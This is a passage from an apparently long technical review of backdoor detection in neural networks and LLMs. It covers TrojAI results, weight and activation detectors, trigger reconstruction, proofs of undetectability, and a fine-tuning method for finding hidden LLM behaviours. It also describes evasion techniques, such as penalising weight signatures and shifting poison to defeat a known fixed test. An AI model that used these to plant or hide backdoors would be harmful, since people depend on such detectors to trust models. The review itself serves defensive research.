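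Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest).

With averages of 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.015 and 0.030, Q is 0.015/0.020 = 0.75. For a network with eight classes, the threshold for an outlier at 90% confidence is 0.468 in standard tables.

The team applied the test to 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from TrojAI. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones. These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the threshold using the same networks. For photo filters, at a false alarm rate of 9%, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2%, but a table gives 16.3%. The 2% is hard to believe because the table gives a miss rate of 4.7% even at a false alarm rate of 44.6%. If the table is right, the test still found most of the filter backdoors without any images.

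A backdoor can leave this signature in the weights and still go unnoticed. In one network that estimated people's ages, the backdoor raised the target's average weight, but that average had started so low that it still did not stand out. A defender could have seen the change by comparing the network with the clean original.

An attacker who runs the training can also hide the signature. Fields and colleagues added a penalty on the gap between the target's average weight and the overall average, which brought the target's row into line with the others. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty also shifted a large group of the target's weights to the same small negative value. Fields and colleagues could easily see this shift in a plot, but their Q test would not detect it.

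### Linear classifiers trained on other networks' weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that backdoored networks generally do not have larger weights than clean ones, even though they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In a set of TrojAI image classifiers, the overall size of the weights separated clean from backdoored networks no better than chance. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some information about the backdoor.

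Huster and colleagues therefore let a classifier learn which individual weights matter. They write all of a network's weights as one long list T and compute the probability that it has a backdoor as

1 / (1 + exp(−(W · T + b))),

where a training procedure fits W and b to reference models of the same design. Since T can have hundreds of millions of entries and the defender may have only a hundred reference models, the method first selects the 25 most informative blocks of weights, and then the 1,000 weights within them that best separate clean from backdoored networks. If all the networks started from the same public network, the method also subtracts that network's weights.

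Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, reorders a network's weights without changing its behaviour. The same position in T can therefore mean different things in different networks trained from random weights. Sorting the weights within each block removes the effect of this reordering but loses each weight's position.

Huster and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST networks trained from random weights. It hurt detection for networks fine-tuned from a shared starting point, lowering the AUC of one design from 1.0 to 0.80.

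The method generally needed about 50 reference models of the same design as the suspect network. It can work on an unfamiliar trigger if everything else stays the same. On small networks that classified pictures of clothing, detectors trained on one kind of trigger and tested on another had an AUC between 0.83 and 1.0. AUC isn't tied to a particular threshold, so these results do not give a false alarm rate.

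### TrojAI and its first round

The TrojAI programme tested both approaches on a larger scale. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran it as a series of competitions. In each round, teams used networks labelled as clean or backdoored to build a detector. They submitted the detector as software, and NIST ran it offline on networks the teams had never seen, so the teams could not inspect the test networks by hand.

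NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes the first round. It had 1,000 training networks in three standard designs, and half of the networks had a backdoor. Each network learned to recognise five invented traffic signs, drawn from a collection of 600, with an accuracy above 99%. A program varied the weather and the angle and position of the signs in the composite street scenes, and added noise. The triggers were polygons with 3 to 12 sides, placed on the sign.

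NIST varied three factors to learn what makes a backdoor hard to detect. The polygon covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign, poisoned images made up roughly 10% or 50% of the target class, and the network had one of the three designs. None of these factors predicted how well detection worked.

This seems to conflict with the theory that stronger triggers and more poison make a backdoor easier to learn, and with Tran and colleagues' finding that poison stands out more when the network has learned the trigger well. But even at the weakest settings in Round 1, poisoned images made up at least 5% of the target class, which is probably enough for a network to learn a polygon thoroughly. Fields and colleagues did find a relationship between the amount of poison and Q in their TrojAI networks, but it was weak for polygons, with a correlation of 0.27. The amount of poison therefore accounted for about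 7% of the variation in Q.

The round also showed that artificial data does not guarantee correct labels. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the official record of the training set, four of the training networks labeled as poisoned had no trigger because of a software bug. Two of the 100 test networks had the same fault, so a perfect detector would have appeared to make two mistakes.

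### Which approach did better

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially once networks grew larger. It achieved an AUC of at least 0.91 in each of the first four image rounds. They describe weight analysis as fast and most effective on small networks when many reference models are available. They argue that in larger networks, a backdoor can spread over many weights that the main task hardly uses, so each weight changes too little to stand out.

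The results of individual rounds suggest that the similarity between reference and test networks matters at least as much as size. Three rounds allow a comparison between the linear classifier and the best reported reconstruction method:

| Round | Linear classifier on weights (AUC) | Trigger reconstruction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
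| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

In the last of these rounds, the test networks differed from the reference models in both data and triggers. The linear classifier did little better than guessing, and a detector based on summary statistics of the weights reached only 0.75. ODSCAN, which reconstructs the trigger, won with 0.93. It searches each suspect network from scratch, so it depends less on what earlier backdoors looked like.

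Different teams built these detectors, so some of the gaps in performance may reflect how well each team implemented its method. In two of the early image rounds, one team's reconstruction method had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.61, while the best reconstruction methods reached 0.92 and 0.93.

The approaches also differ greatly in running time. The detector based on weight statistics classified all the networks in one malware-detection round in about ten minutes. For object detection, older reconstruction methods took an average of 50 hours per network because they had to consider every object in the image as well as every class. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. One TrojAI team suggests screening networks by their weights first, then trying to reconstruct a trigger in the suspicious ones. This would save time and give the defender a reconstructed trigger to check, but a backdoor with no detectable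 effect on the weights would pass the first stage.

### Detectors fitted to their reference models

NIST also tested how far the detectors had learned general features of backdoors. It ran detectors built for the second, third and fourth image rounds, each on the networks from the other two. All three rounds involved classifying images, yet many detectors did well only on the round they were built for. One team's best third-round detectors did poorly on the second and fourth rounds. Another team's third-round detectors worked on second-round networks, but none worked well on fourth-round networks.

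This second team's detectors improved with experience. Some that it built for the fourth round also did well on the second and reasonably well on the third. The team had by then seen more kinds of backdoor, so it apparently relied less on the peculiarities of any one set.

Some detectors also failed on new networks from their own round. In the fourth round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the reference models but poorly on the hidden test networks. The team's next submission did worse on the reference models but well enough on the hidden ones to meet the programme's target. The team's reported results for that round came from trigger reconstruction, so searching for a trigger doesn't prevent overfitting. The final decision still depends on thresholds or a classifier, which the team has to tune on networks it already knows to be clean or backdoored.

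Teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores, so they might also have tuned their detectors to the test networks. NIST checked for this with another set of networks it had held back. In the cases it examined, detectors did about as well on that set as on the test networks, so such tuning was probably not a serious problem.

A high score in a TrojAI round shows that a detector works on new networks from the same production process. Accuracy will probably be lower when defenders don't know how an attacker made a backdoor, especially if the detector relies heavily on reference models.

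### How far TrojAI tested activations

TrojAI's results provide much less evidence about activation-based detection. The programme assumed that the defender has no training data, and finding poisoned examples was outside its initial scope, apart from some limited exploration. Activation clustering and spectral signatures were therefore never among the main methods competing in it.

Some teams used activations in other ways. The closest comparison with trigger reconstruction comes from the first round, where the topological detector of Zheng and colleagues classified at most 77% of the networks correctly. Trigger reconstruction had an AUC of 0.91 in that round, which corresponds to about 83% correct at the best threshold if the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width. Reconstruction therefore seems to have done better, but the two results come from different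 test sets.

Activations worked better for screening individual inputs. One team trained a program to compare a suspect network's activations for a new image with those for 300 clean images, and to reject the image if it seemed to contain a trigger. TrojAI scored such defences by multiplying the share of the attack success rate they removed by the share of accuracy they preserved. The program scored 0.79 on traffic-sign networks, compared with 0.52 for a method that pruned weights. Its training used 288 networks, half of them backdoored, along with examples of triggered images, which an ordinary defender would not have.

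Other researchers in the programme examined how language models distribute their attention among the words of an input. In backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model, the trigger word drew attention regardless of context, and the researchers used this to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In a later study, researchers measured attention to known triggers in larger models and reported finding few earlier attempts to examine the internal representations of backdoored language models.

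The final report also covers linear probing, which trains a linear classifier on a network's internal representations. Reese and colleagues group it with the programme's interpretability studies, separate from weight analysis and trigger reconstruction, the two main detection strategies they identify. Their ranking of those two strategies is based on years of competition, but neither was compared with activation-based methods in a similar contest.

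## The case that a backdoor need leave no trace

Every detector described so far looks for something that separates a planted rule from what a network learns on its own, such as a cluster of activations, a small reconstructed trigger or a shift in the weights. Sceptics doubt that such a difference has to exist. Some argue that a trigger is just another feature in the training data that predicts a label, and others prove limits on what any detector can achieve.

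### A trigger as one more feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the practice of treating poisoned examples as outliers. Spectral signatures and similar methods borrow from robust statistics, where the analyst assumes something about the clean data, for instance that they are roughly Gaussian, and looks for points that don't fit. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so an unusual group of images within a class could be poisoned or could show a rare breed of dog.

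Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the correct label, "cat", unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat, so the hat worked as a trigger. With more careful editing, a defender would have no way to tell this training set from one with real photographs of cats in hats.

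Some triggers work even when no one has planted a backdoor. Adding a small tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make an ordinary network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes the label "deer" more likely.

The argument is partly about what counts as a backdoor. A network with the hat backdoor responds to hats, and a defender could presumably find that response in its activations. But the network also responds to ears and whiskers, and its response to hats need not differ from those in any way that shows somebody planted it.

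This objection is much weaker for artificial data, where the researcher knows which features are natural. A detector may succeed there partly because of that knowledge, which nobody has about photographs.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

TrojAI's results suggest that the problem also arises in practice. For each of 12 rounds, Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and counted the clean networks that at least half of these detectors misjudged as backdoored. These made up between 1% and 14% of the clean networks in a round. When different detectors make the same mistake, the cause probably lies in the network, though it need not be a natural backdoor. In some rounds, the misjudged networks had tended to receive stronger adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed images). In others, many of them shared a source dataset.

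In a separate experiment, the researchers searched for natural backdoors by optimising patches to make each of a set of traffic-sign networks from a later round misread the signs. Large patches usually worked on both clean and backdoored networks. Small patches on the sign, which imitated the planted polygons, worked less well. In some cases the optimisation had recovered a planted trigger. Excluding those cases, success rates were similar in clean and backdoored networks. Plain black patches and random noise did worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign does not explain the effect.

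The natural backdoors were weaker than the planted ones. Apart from the rediscovered triggers, no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always succeeded. At least half of the teams misjudged only one of the 108 clean networks in that round, so the natural backdoors rarely caused false positives.

Planted backdoors may still closely resemble ones that arise naturally. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, including patches, in networks trained on clean data. Some shortcuts don't look like triggers. Reese and colleagues found that a classifier of satellite images had a markedly different error rate on military facilities in pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. They chose that hour because it gave the largest difference among many time windows,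 which probably exaggerates the effect.

### Looking for the strongest feature

If natural and planted triggers differ mainly in strength, a defender can look for the strongest feature in the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker's trigger is that feature. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's feature first.

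They define strength by the effect of adding one more example. Let g(k) be a network's average margin on examples that contain the feature, after training on exactly k other such examples. The margin is the score for the example's label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A clean network does not respond to the trigger, so g(0) is low. If the backdoor succeeds, g is high once all the poison is present. The strength must therefore be large somewhere in between.

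Their detector needs the training data but does not examine activations:

1. It trains 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each example, it fits a linear formula that predicts the margin from which training examples the network saw. The weights in this formula measure how much each example supports the others.
3. It searches for groups of examples that support one another strongly. An exact search takes too long, so it improves random groups step by step, with 1,000 starts for each of ten group sizes.
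4. It scores examples by how often they appear in the resulting groups, removes the top 10% and retrains.

The team tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four of which left the labels correct. One of the rival methods, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that poisoned examples do not help a network classify clean ones. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the attacks, where accuracy on triggered images means the share that still receive their true label:

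| Defence | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2–87.1% | 10.7–75.6% |
| Activation clustering | 84.8–86.9% | 10.8–82.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 84.9–85.9% | 13.3–85.6% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 85.9–86.5% | 71.3–86.2% |
| Strongest feature | 83.4–85.1% | 83.1–85.1% |

The new detector was the only one that worked against all eight attacks, though it lowered clean accuracy by one to three points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on six of the attacks but worse on the other two, which left the labels correct, so each method worked well where its assumption held.

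The assumption about strength failed at first in one experiment with 5% poison. Half of the training set already contained enough poison to teach the trigger fully, so adding another poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this, but the team diagnosed the problem by looking at the poisoned examples, which a real defender could not do. All eight attacks also used small artificial patterns, so the experiments don't show whether the detector would find the hats.

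### The backdoor-detection game

The theoretical argument starts from exact rules. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1 for every input:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\*, an ordinary input from that distribution.
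3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, with equal probability, and must decide which it is.

The defender has a full description of the function and can see its answers on random inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

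In this game, the defender judges a particular input. Work up to 2026, including *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, considers defenders who judge whole networks. It proves that, under stated assumptions, no practical defender can reliably tell some backdoored networks from ones without a backdoor, even with all the weights.

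A very small class of functions illustrates the game. Let the inputs be the 1,024 strings of ten bits, all equally likely. Each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input, which it "marks", and 0 on all the others. Suppose f marks the input a. The trigger x\* is almost certainly a different input, so f outputs 0 on it and f\* must output 1. The only function in the class that does so is the one that marks x\*.

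The defender can therefore flag any input on which the function outputs 1. This raises a false alarm on a function with no backdoor with probability 1/1,024. It misses the backdoor only if x\* is a, which is equally unlikely. The defender wins with probability 1,023/1,024, even though f and f\* differ on only two inputs.

If the attacker saw x\* before choosing f, it could make f the function that marks x\* and let f\* mark another input at random. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would receive a function that marks a random input, together with an unrelated input, and could do no better than guess. The trigger is therefore drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f.

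### When the defender can win

For larger classes, the result depends on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 in the example, because no function there can answer 1 on two inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − c·d·ε),

where c stays between two positive constants. With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is far below 1/d.

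The defender wins by relearning the function from a small sample of its own outputs, repeating this with fresh samples, and taking a majority vote on the suspect input. If the vote disagrees with the function's output, the defender raises an alarm. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which f\* differs from f, so most of the relearned functions are trained only on outputs that match f. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the error from learning is at most 0.5%.

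If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can restrict the inputs to d points that the class can label in every possible way, and choose f to be a random labelling of them. Changing the label of x\* gives another random labelling, so the defender cannot tell from the function whether it has been changed.

Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient learning algorithm does, but relearning a function can take exponential time. For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. In a companion article, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that such circuits can express essentially anything neural networks can. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precisely hidden, though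 trained networks are already hard for people to read.

Examining how a function reaches its answer can take much less computation than learning the function again. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a million reaches a given leaf 20 questions deep. To change the answer on x\* and on almost no other input, the attacker needs x\* to reach a deep leaf in f or f\*. For ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, at least one of the two leaves must be 20 or more questions deep. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs get that far. The defender can therefore run the tree once and flag the input if its leaf is at least 20 questions deep.

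This defence supports the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection, but that idea can fail for other functions. Christiano and colleagues give a Boolean formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender who checks each gate for rare activity would find nothing. In a rewritten version of the same formula, the backdoor causes a very rare event, so whether the check works depends on how the function is written.

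### Attackers who can alter only the training data

The proofs of computational infeasibility assume an attacker who writes the function or runs the training. A dishonest data curator can do neither, and the proofs do not show that ordinary training on poisoned data would hide the resulting rule. The defender's guarantee in the game doesn't apply here either, because it assumes a random trigger and a curator chooses the trigger deliberately.

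Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider attackers who alter only the data. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can beat guessing against every attack, even if the defender has all the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. They also calculate how many training examples a defender would need to keep the error rate to 10% when the number of possible examples is finite. For images in the MNIST format, the defender would need at least 10⁹⁴².

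Numbers this large come from allowing almost any change to the data. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of a vast number of images, and the attacker draws from a secret 0.1% of them. Nothing looks unusual until the data include so many images that some appear twice. The definition does not require the attacker's examples to teach the network anything, so the theorem also covers changes that would be useless as attacks. The bound no longer applies if the altered examples could never occur in clean data, as with the bright pixel in MNIST's dark corner.

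Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the attack works, using two Gaussian clouds centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with a standard deviation of 0.5. The detector multiplies each point by its label, projects the result onto one fixed direction, and checks whether the values follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the direction can choose a shift that leaves the bell curve unchanged. Poisoning about half of 150 examples moved the classifier's boundary without triggering the detector.

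But by the same calculation, the poisoned points lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones when measured at right angles to the chosen direction, so a defender who checked both directions would easily have found them. The example shows that an attacker can evade a known, fixed test, but it doesn't show that the data contain no evidence of the attack. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors need assumptions about the attacker or the data, and they accept that detection can work in specific settings.

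Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when this weaker attacker can succeed. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a class of classifiers can label arbitrarily while still classifying all clean data correctly. A backdoor is possible if the attacker's triggers can move inputs into such a set. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates their result that an attack meeting their conditions cannot succeed when the capacity is zero.

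A linear classifier has this spare capacity whenever the clean data leave some direction unused. But requiring every clean input to be classified correctly is strict. Gaussian clouds fill every dimension, so they leave a linear classifier no spare capacity. Seddik and Seddik's fixed-feature model still learned a partial backdoor on such data by making slightly different mistakes on clean inputs.

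Manoj and Blum also describe a case in which the defender can detect the poison without knowing the trigger. Suppose some linear classifier separates the clean classes with a margin γ, meaning that every clean point lies at least γ from the boundary, and the trigger moves points by no more than γ. Poisoned points then lie so close to clean points with the opposite label that no linear classifier can keep both at least γ from its boundary. With enough poisoned examples, a defender who requires that margin will find that no choice of weights removes all the training errors. This test can miss a trigger that moves points by more than γ.

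## Whether learning a trigger must leave a measurable trace

A backdoored network gives different answers to a stop sign with a sticker and to the same sign without one, so its activations for the two must differ somewhere. A defender who knew the trigger could measure that difference. The dispute is over whether defenders who don't know the trigger can detect the backdoor. They need poisoned examples to differ from genuine members of the target class, or the whole network to differ from a clean one. They also need a statistic that reveals the difference even though they don't know where to look.

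A detector that finds nothing may have missed a trace that another detector would find. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2018 that anyone designing an undetectable attack would have to rule out spectral signatures or show that training never creates them. The undetectability proofs do neither for ordinary training on poisoned data.

### The trace in a single neuron

The quadratic neuron of Seddik and Seddik is simple enough that we can calculate how large a trace a working backdoor leaves. They don't make this calculation, but it follows from their model in a few steps. With S = 1.5, T = 1 and π = 0.01, a trigger of strength 4.08 gives an attack success rate of about 50%, and the label contamination among examples labelled −1 is ε = 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099.

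Let t be an example's position along the trigger direction, in standard deviations of the noise. Clean examples have mean 0 and variance 1, and poisoned ones have mean 4.08 and variance 1. The variance of a mixture is the weighted average of the two variances plus ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap between the means:

1 + 0.0099 × 0.9901 × 4.08² ≈ 1.16.

The neuron's learned feature is t²/2. For clean examples, it has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. For poisoned examples, the mean is (4.08² + 1)/2 ≈ 8.82 and the variance is 0.5 + 4.08² ≈ 17.15. The gap between the means is 8.32, so the variance of the mixture is

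0.9901 × 0.5 + 0.0099 × 17.15 + 0.0099 × 0.9901 × 8.32² ≈ 1.34.

The poison thus multiplies the variance by 1.16 in the raw data and by 2.7 in the learned feature. This helps a spectral method find the right direction, because it selects directions of high variance. But individual poisoned examples are no easier to tell from clean ones. The feature depends only on the size of t, so a threshold on the feature flags the same examples as a threshold on the size of t. Either threshold catches about 93% of poisoned examples when set to flag 1% of clean ones.

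The separation lemma gives no guarantee here because the gap between the groups is too small. If σ² is the poisoned group's variance of 17.15, the lemma requires a squared gap of 6σ²/ε, or about 10,400, in the learned feature, but the actual squared gap is 69. In the raw data, the lemma requires a squared gap of 606, and the trigger produces one of 17. By this measure, the learned feature falls further short than the raw data because squaring spreads out the poisoned group.

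The difference between the two traces grows as poison becomes rarer. To keep the same success rate, the attacker has to hold π(αT)⁴ constant, and the gap between the means adds about a quarter of that quantity to the feature's variance. The raw variance rises by only about π(αT)², which shrinks:

| Poison fraction π | Trigger strength for 50% success | Raw variance (1 without poison) | Feature variance (0.5 without poison) |
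|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 0.1% | 7.3 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| 0.01% | 12.9 | 1.02 | 1.21 |

In this model, an attacker must add a fixed amount of variance to the learned feature to reach a given success rate, however rare the poison. But the model has only one feature, which points exactly at the trigger. A layer of a real network has many features, and some may vary more than the one that detects the trigger.

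### A trace that the older statistic missed

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that, in image classifiers, poisoned images often differ from clean ones along directions in which the clean images vary relatively little.

Suppose clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and 2% of the examples are poisoned and shifted 5 units along the second axis. The variances are 100 and 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 25 = 1.49. The spectral signatures method scores examples along the first axis, which contains no information about the poison. If the defender first divides each axis by the clean standard deviation, the variances become 1 and 1.49, and the method scores examples along the second axis instead.

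Statisticians call this rescaling "whitening." It requires the covariance of the clean data, which the defender doesn't have. Whitening with the covariance of all the data would fail in this example, because it would set both variances to 1 and erase the signature.

SPECTRE therefore uses robust covariance estimation, which approximates the clean covariance from contaminated data. The algorithm computes the covariance and searches for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies much more across the examples than it would across Gaussian data. If it finds one, it discards the examples with the most extreme values of that function and starts again. The theory assumes Gaussian clean data and a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10's 5,000 images per class are too few for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to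 a smaller number of main directions, which it chooses automatically.

The final step is a new outlier score. After whitening, a direction with no extra variance gets a weight of 1 and the direction with the most gets e⁴ ≈ 55, with the others in between. An example's score is the weighted sum of its squared coordinates along all the directions. This is a compromise between using only the top direction, as Tran and colleagues do, and using the example's total squared length. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring along the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, scoring by total length left 3, and the new score left none.

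Hayase and colleagues tested both methods on the same layer of the same networks. The poisoned images were trucks labelled as deer, and the trigger was one coloured pixel, three pixels or a faint periodic pattern. In the three-pixel attack, test images have all three pixels but each poisoned training image has only one, which spreads the signature over several directions.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Attack success after retraining | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
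|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 97% | 486 | 0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 62% | 0 | 35% | 122 | 0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 98% | 19 | 98% | 493 | 0.4% |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 91% | 0 | 92% | 123 | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older method discarded about 188 images, all clean. After retraining, the attack succeeded more often than before in the one-pixel case. Much of that rise may be chance, since the team retrained only once per defence, and the success rate fell in the three-pixel case even though no poisoned images had been removed. The counts of removed images don't depend on retraining, and they show that the trace was present in the activations all along. Activation clustering also missed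 most of the poisoned images, finding 11 of the 125 in the one-pixel case even with an oracle to identify the cluster with more poison.

Robust estimation accounted for much of the difference. With three pixels and 250 poisoned images, the new score removed none of the poisoned images without whitening, 119 with ordinary whitening and 245 with robust whitening.

SPECTRE also misses some attacks. Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel and three-pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes. SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poison in every one-pixel attack. In the three-pixel attacks with 125 poisoned images, it removed fewer than half of them for five of the nine pairs. For dogs labelled as cats, it removed only one, and the trigger still worked on the retrained network 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the clean and poisoned representations had merged in an earlier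 layer. If so, little trace of the trigger remained in the layer they examined, though an earlier layer might still have contained it.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a harder case, in which the poisoned images have neither a false label nor a visible trigger. The target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The spectral signatures method flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of those were poisoned. The paper's explanation is that the poisoned images were barely separate from the genuine ones. Hayase and colleagues name this attack as an open problem for defences, so it isn't clear whether robust whitening would reveal a trace.

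Detection also depends on how the attacker trains the network. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that existing detectors fail when the attacker trains the backdoor at an intensity above or below the moderate range.

### Comparing a suspect model with a trained copy

SPECTRE needs the training data. A more recent method looks for a trace in a finished language model, without the training data or the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proceed as follows:

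1. They choose a public model that they assume is clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. They run about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts through the suspect and record its activations in every layer at the end of each prompt.
3. They fine-tune the public model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's.
4. They run new prompts through both models and measure the remaining mismatch, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors, added up over all layers.

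The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect network's normal behaviour but gets no information about the hidden rule. This works like the Mahalanobis detector, except that a trained network describes what is normal instead of a mean and covariance.

The team expresses the mismatch as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. They tested eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each, four of which other researchers had made. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger without activating the backdoor:

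| Trigger | z-score, triggered prompts | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal job plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| A fixed "deployment" tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A memorised suffix (two models) | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |

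All eight backdoors left a clear trace on triggered prompts. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write those prompts and must rely on related ones also scoring highly. To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday topics, including a few deliberately chosen to be close to the triggers. For the first model in the table, prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74. (The paper's appendices give slightly different values for the first group, and up to 5.01 for the second.) Neither group activates the backdoor, so a defender could get close to the trigger without seeing the hidden behaviour.

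This doesn't work for an arbitrary memorised suffix, because it has no related prompts. For those two models, the highest-ranking groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and the like. That suggests someone had tampered with how the models refuse such requests, but it gives no information about the suffix.

The result also depends on the public model. When the team checked two of its Qwen models against a Llama model, the z-scores of triggered prompts fell from 10.4 and 7.7 to 3.0 and 4.0. The Qwen models hadn't changed, so the trace in them was the same, but the defender was less able to detect it.

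### Detection before the backdoor works

The team also tracked the Harry Potter backdoor over its few hundred training steps. Within the first few dozen steps, the score for the related prompts entered the top 5% of groups, while the backdoor still fired on many prompts without the trigger. The score then kept rising until the backdoor became stable.

SPECTRE's results show a similar pattern. With only 31 images carrying a one-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, yet SPECTRE removed 30 of them. Both results suggest that a network can represent a trigger distinctly before the trigger reliably changes its output, which fits the view that learning a trigger creates the trace.

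The language model's early score may partly reflect the topic of its fine-tuning data rather than the backdoor. About half of its backdoor-related training examples were near misses, such as ordinary questions about Harry Potter with ordinary answers, so the suspect had seen far more Harry Potter text in fine-tuning than the copy had. Comparisons of models before and after narrow fine-tuning show that differences in activations can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even on random text, with no backdoor involved. Training a model on the same prompts with only ordinary answers would separate the effect of the topic from that of the backdoor.

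### False alarms

Critics object that many things besides a hidden trigger could make two models disagree, so the method may catch most backdoors but also flag many harmless prompts. The team's plots use a threshold of the top 5%, which includes about 26 of the 518 groups in any model, clean or not. The scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the highest of 518 groups should reach about 3 by chance. A score of 6 therefore stands out, but 2.74 would not unless the defender already knew which group to look at.

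The paper contains an example of such a false alarm. The team had the Harry Potter model generate 512 prompts and ranked them by mismatch. The only prompt about Harry Potter came second, behind a meaningless string of digits.

The researchers have since tried the method on a model fine-tuned in the same way but without poisoned data. The distances were smaller overall, and the top four groups had no common theme. When they made a second copy using different ordinary prompts, three of the four scored much lower, but one group rose sharply. Repeating the procedure removes some false alarms, and looking for a theme among the top groups may help with others. Measuring the false alarm rate would still require testing many clean models.

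The public model can also mislead the defender. If it refuses to discuss a political topic and the suspect doesn't, prompts on that topic will score highly even though nothing is wrong with the suspect. If both models have the same hidden behaviour, the copy reproduces it and the mismatch disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences in how two models refuse requests.

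### Training against the detector

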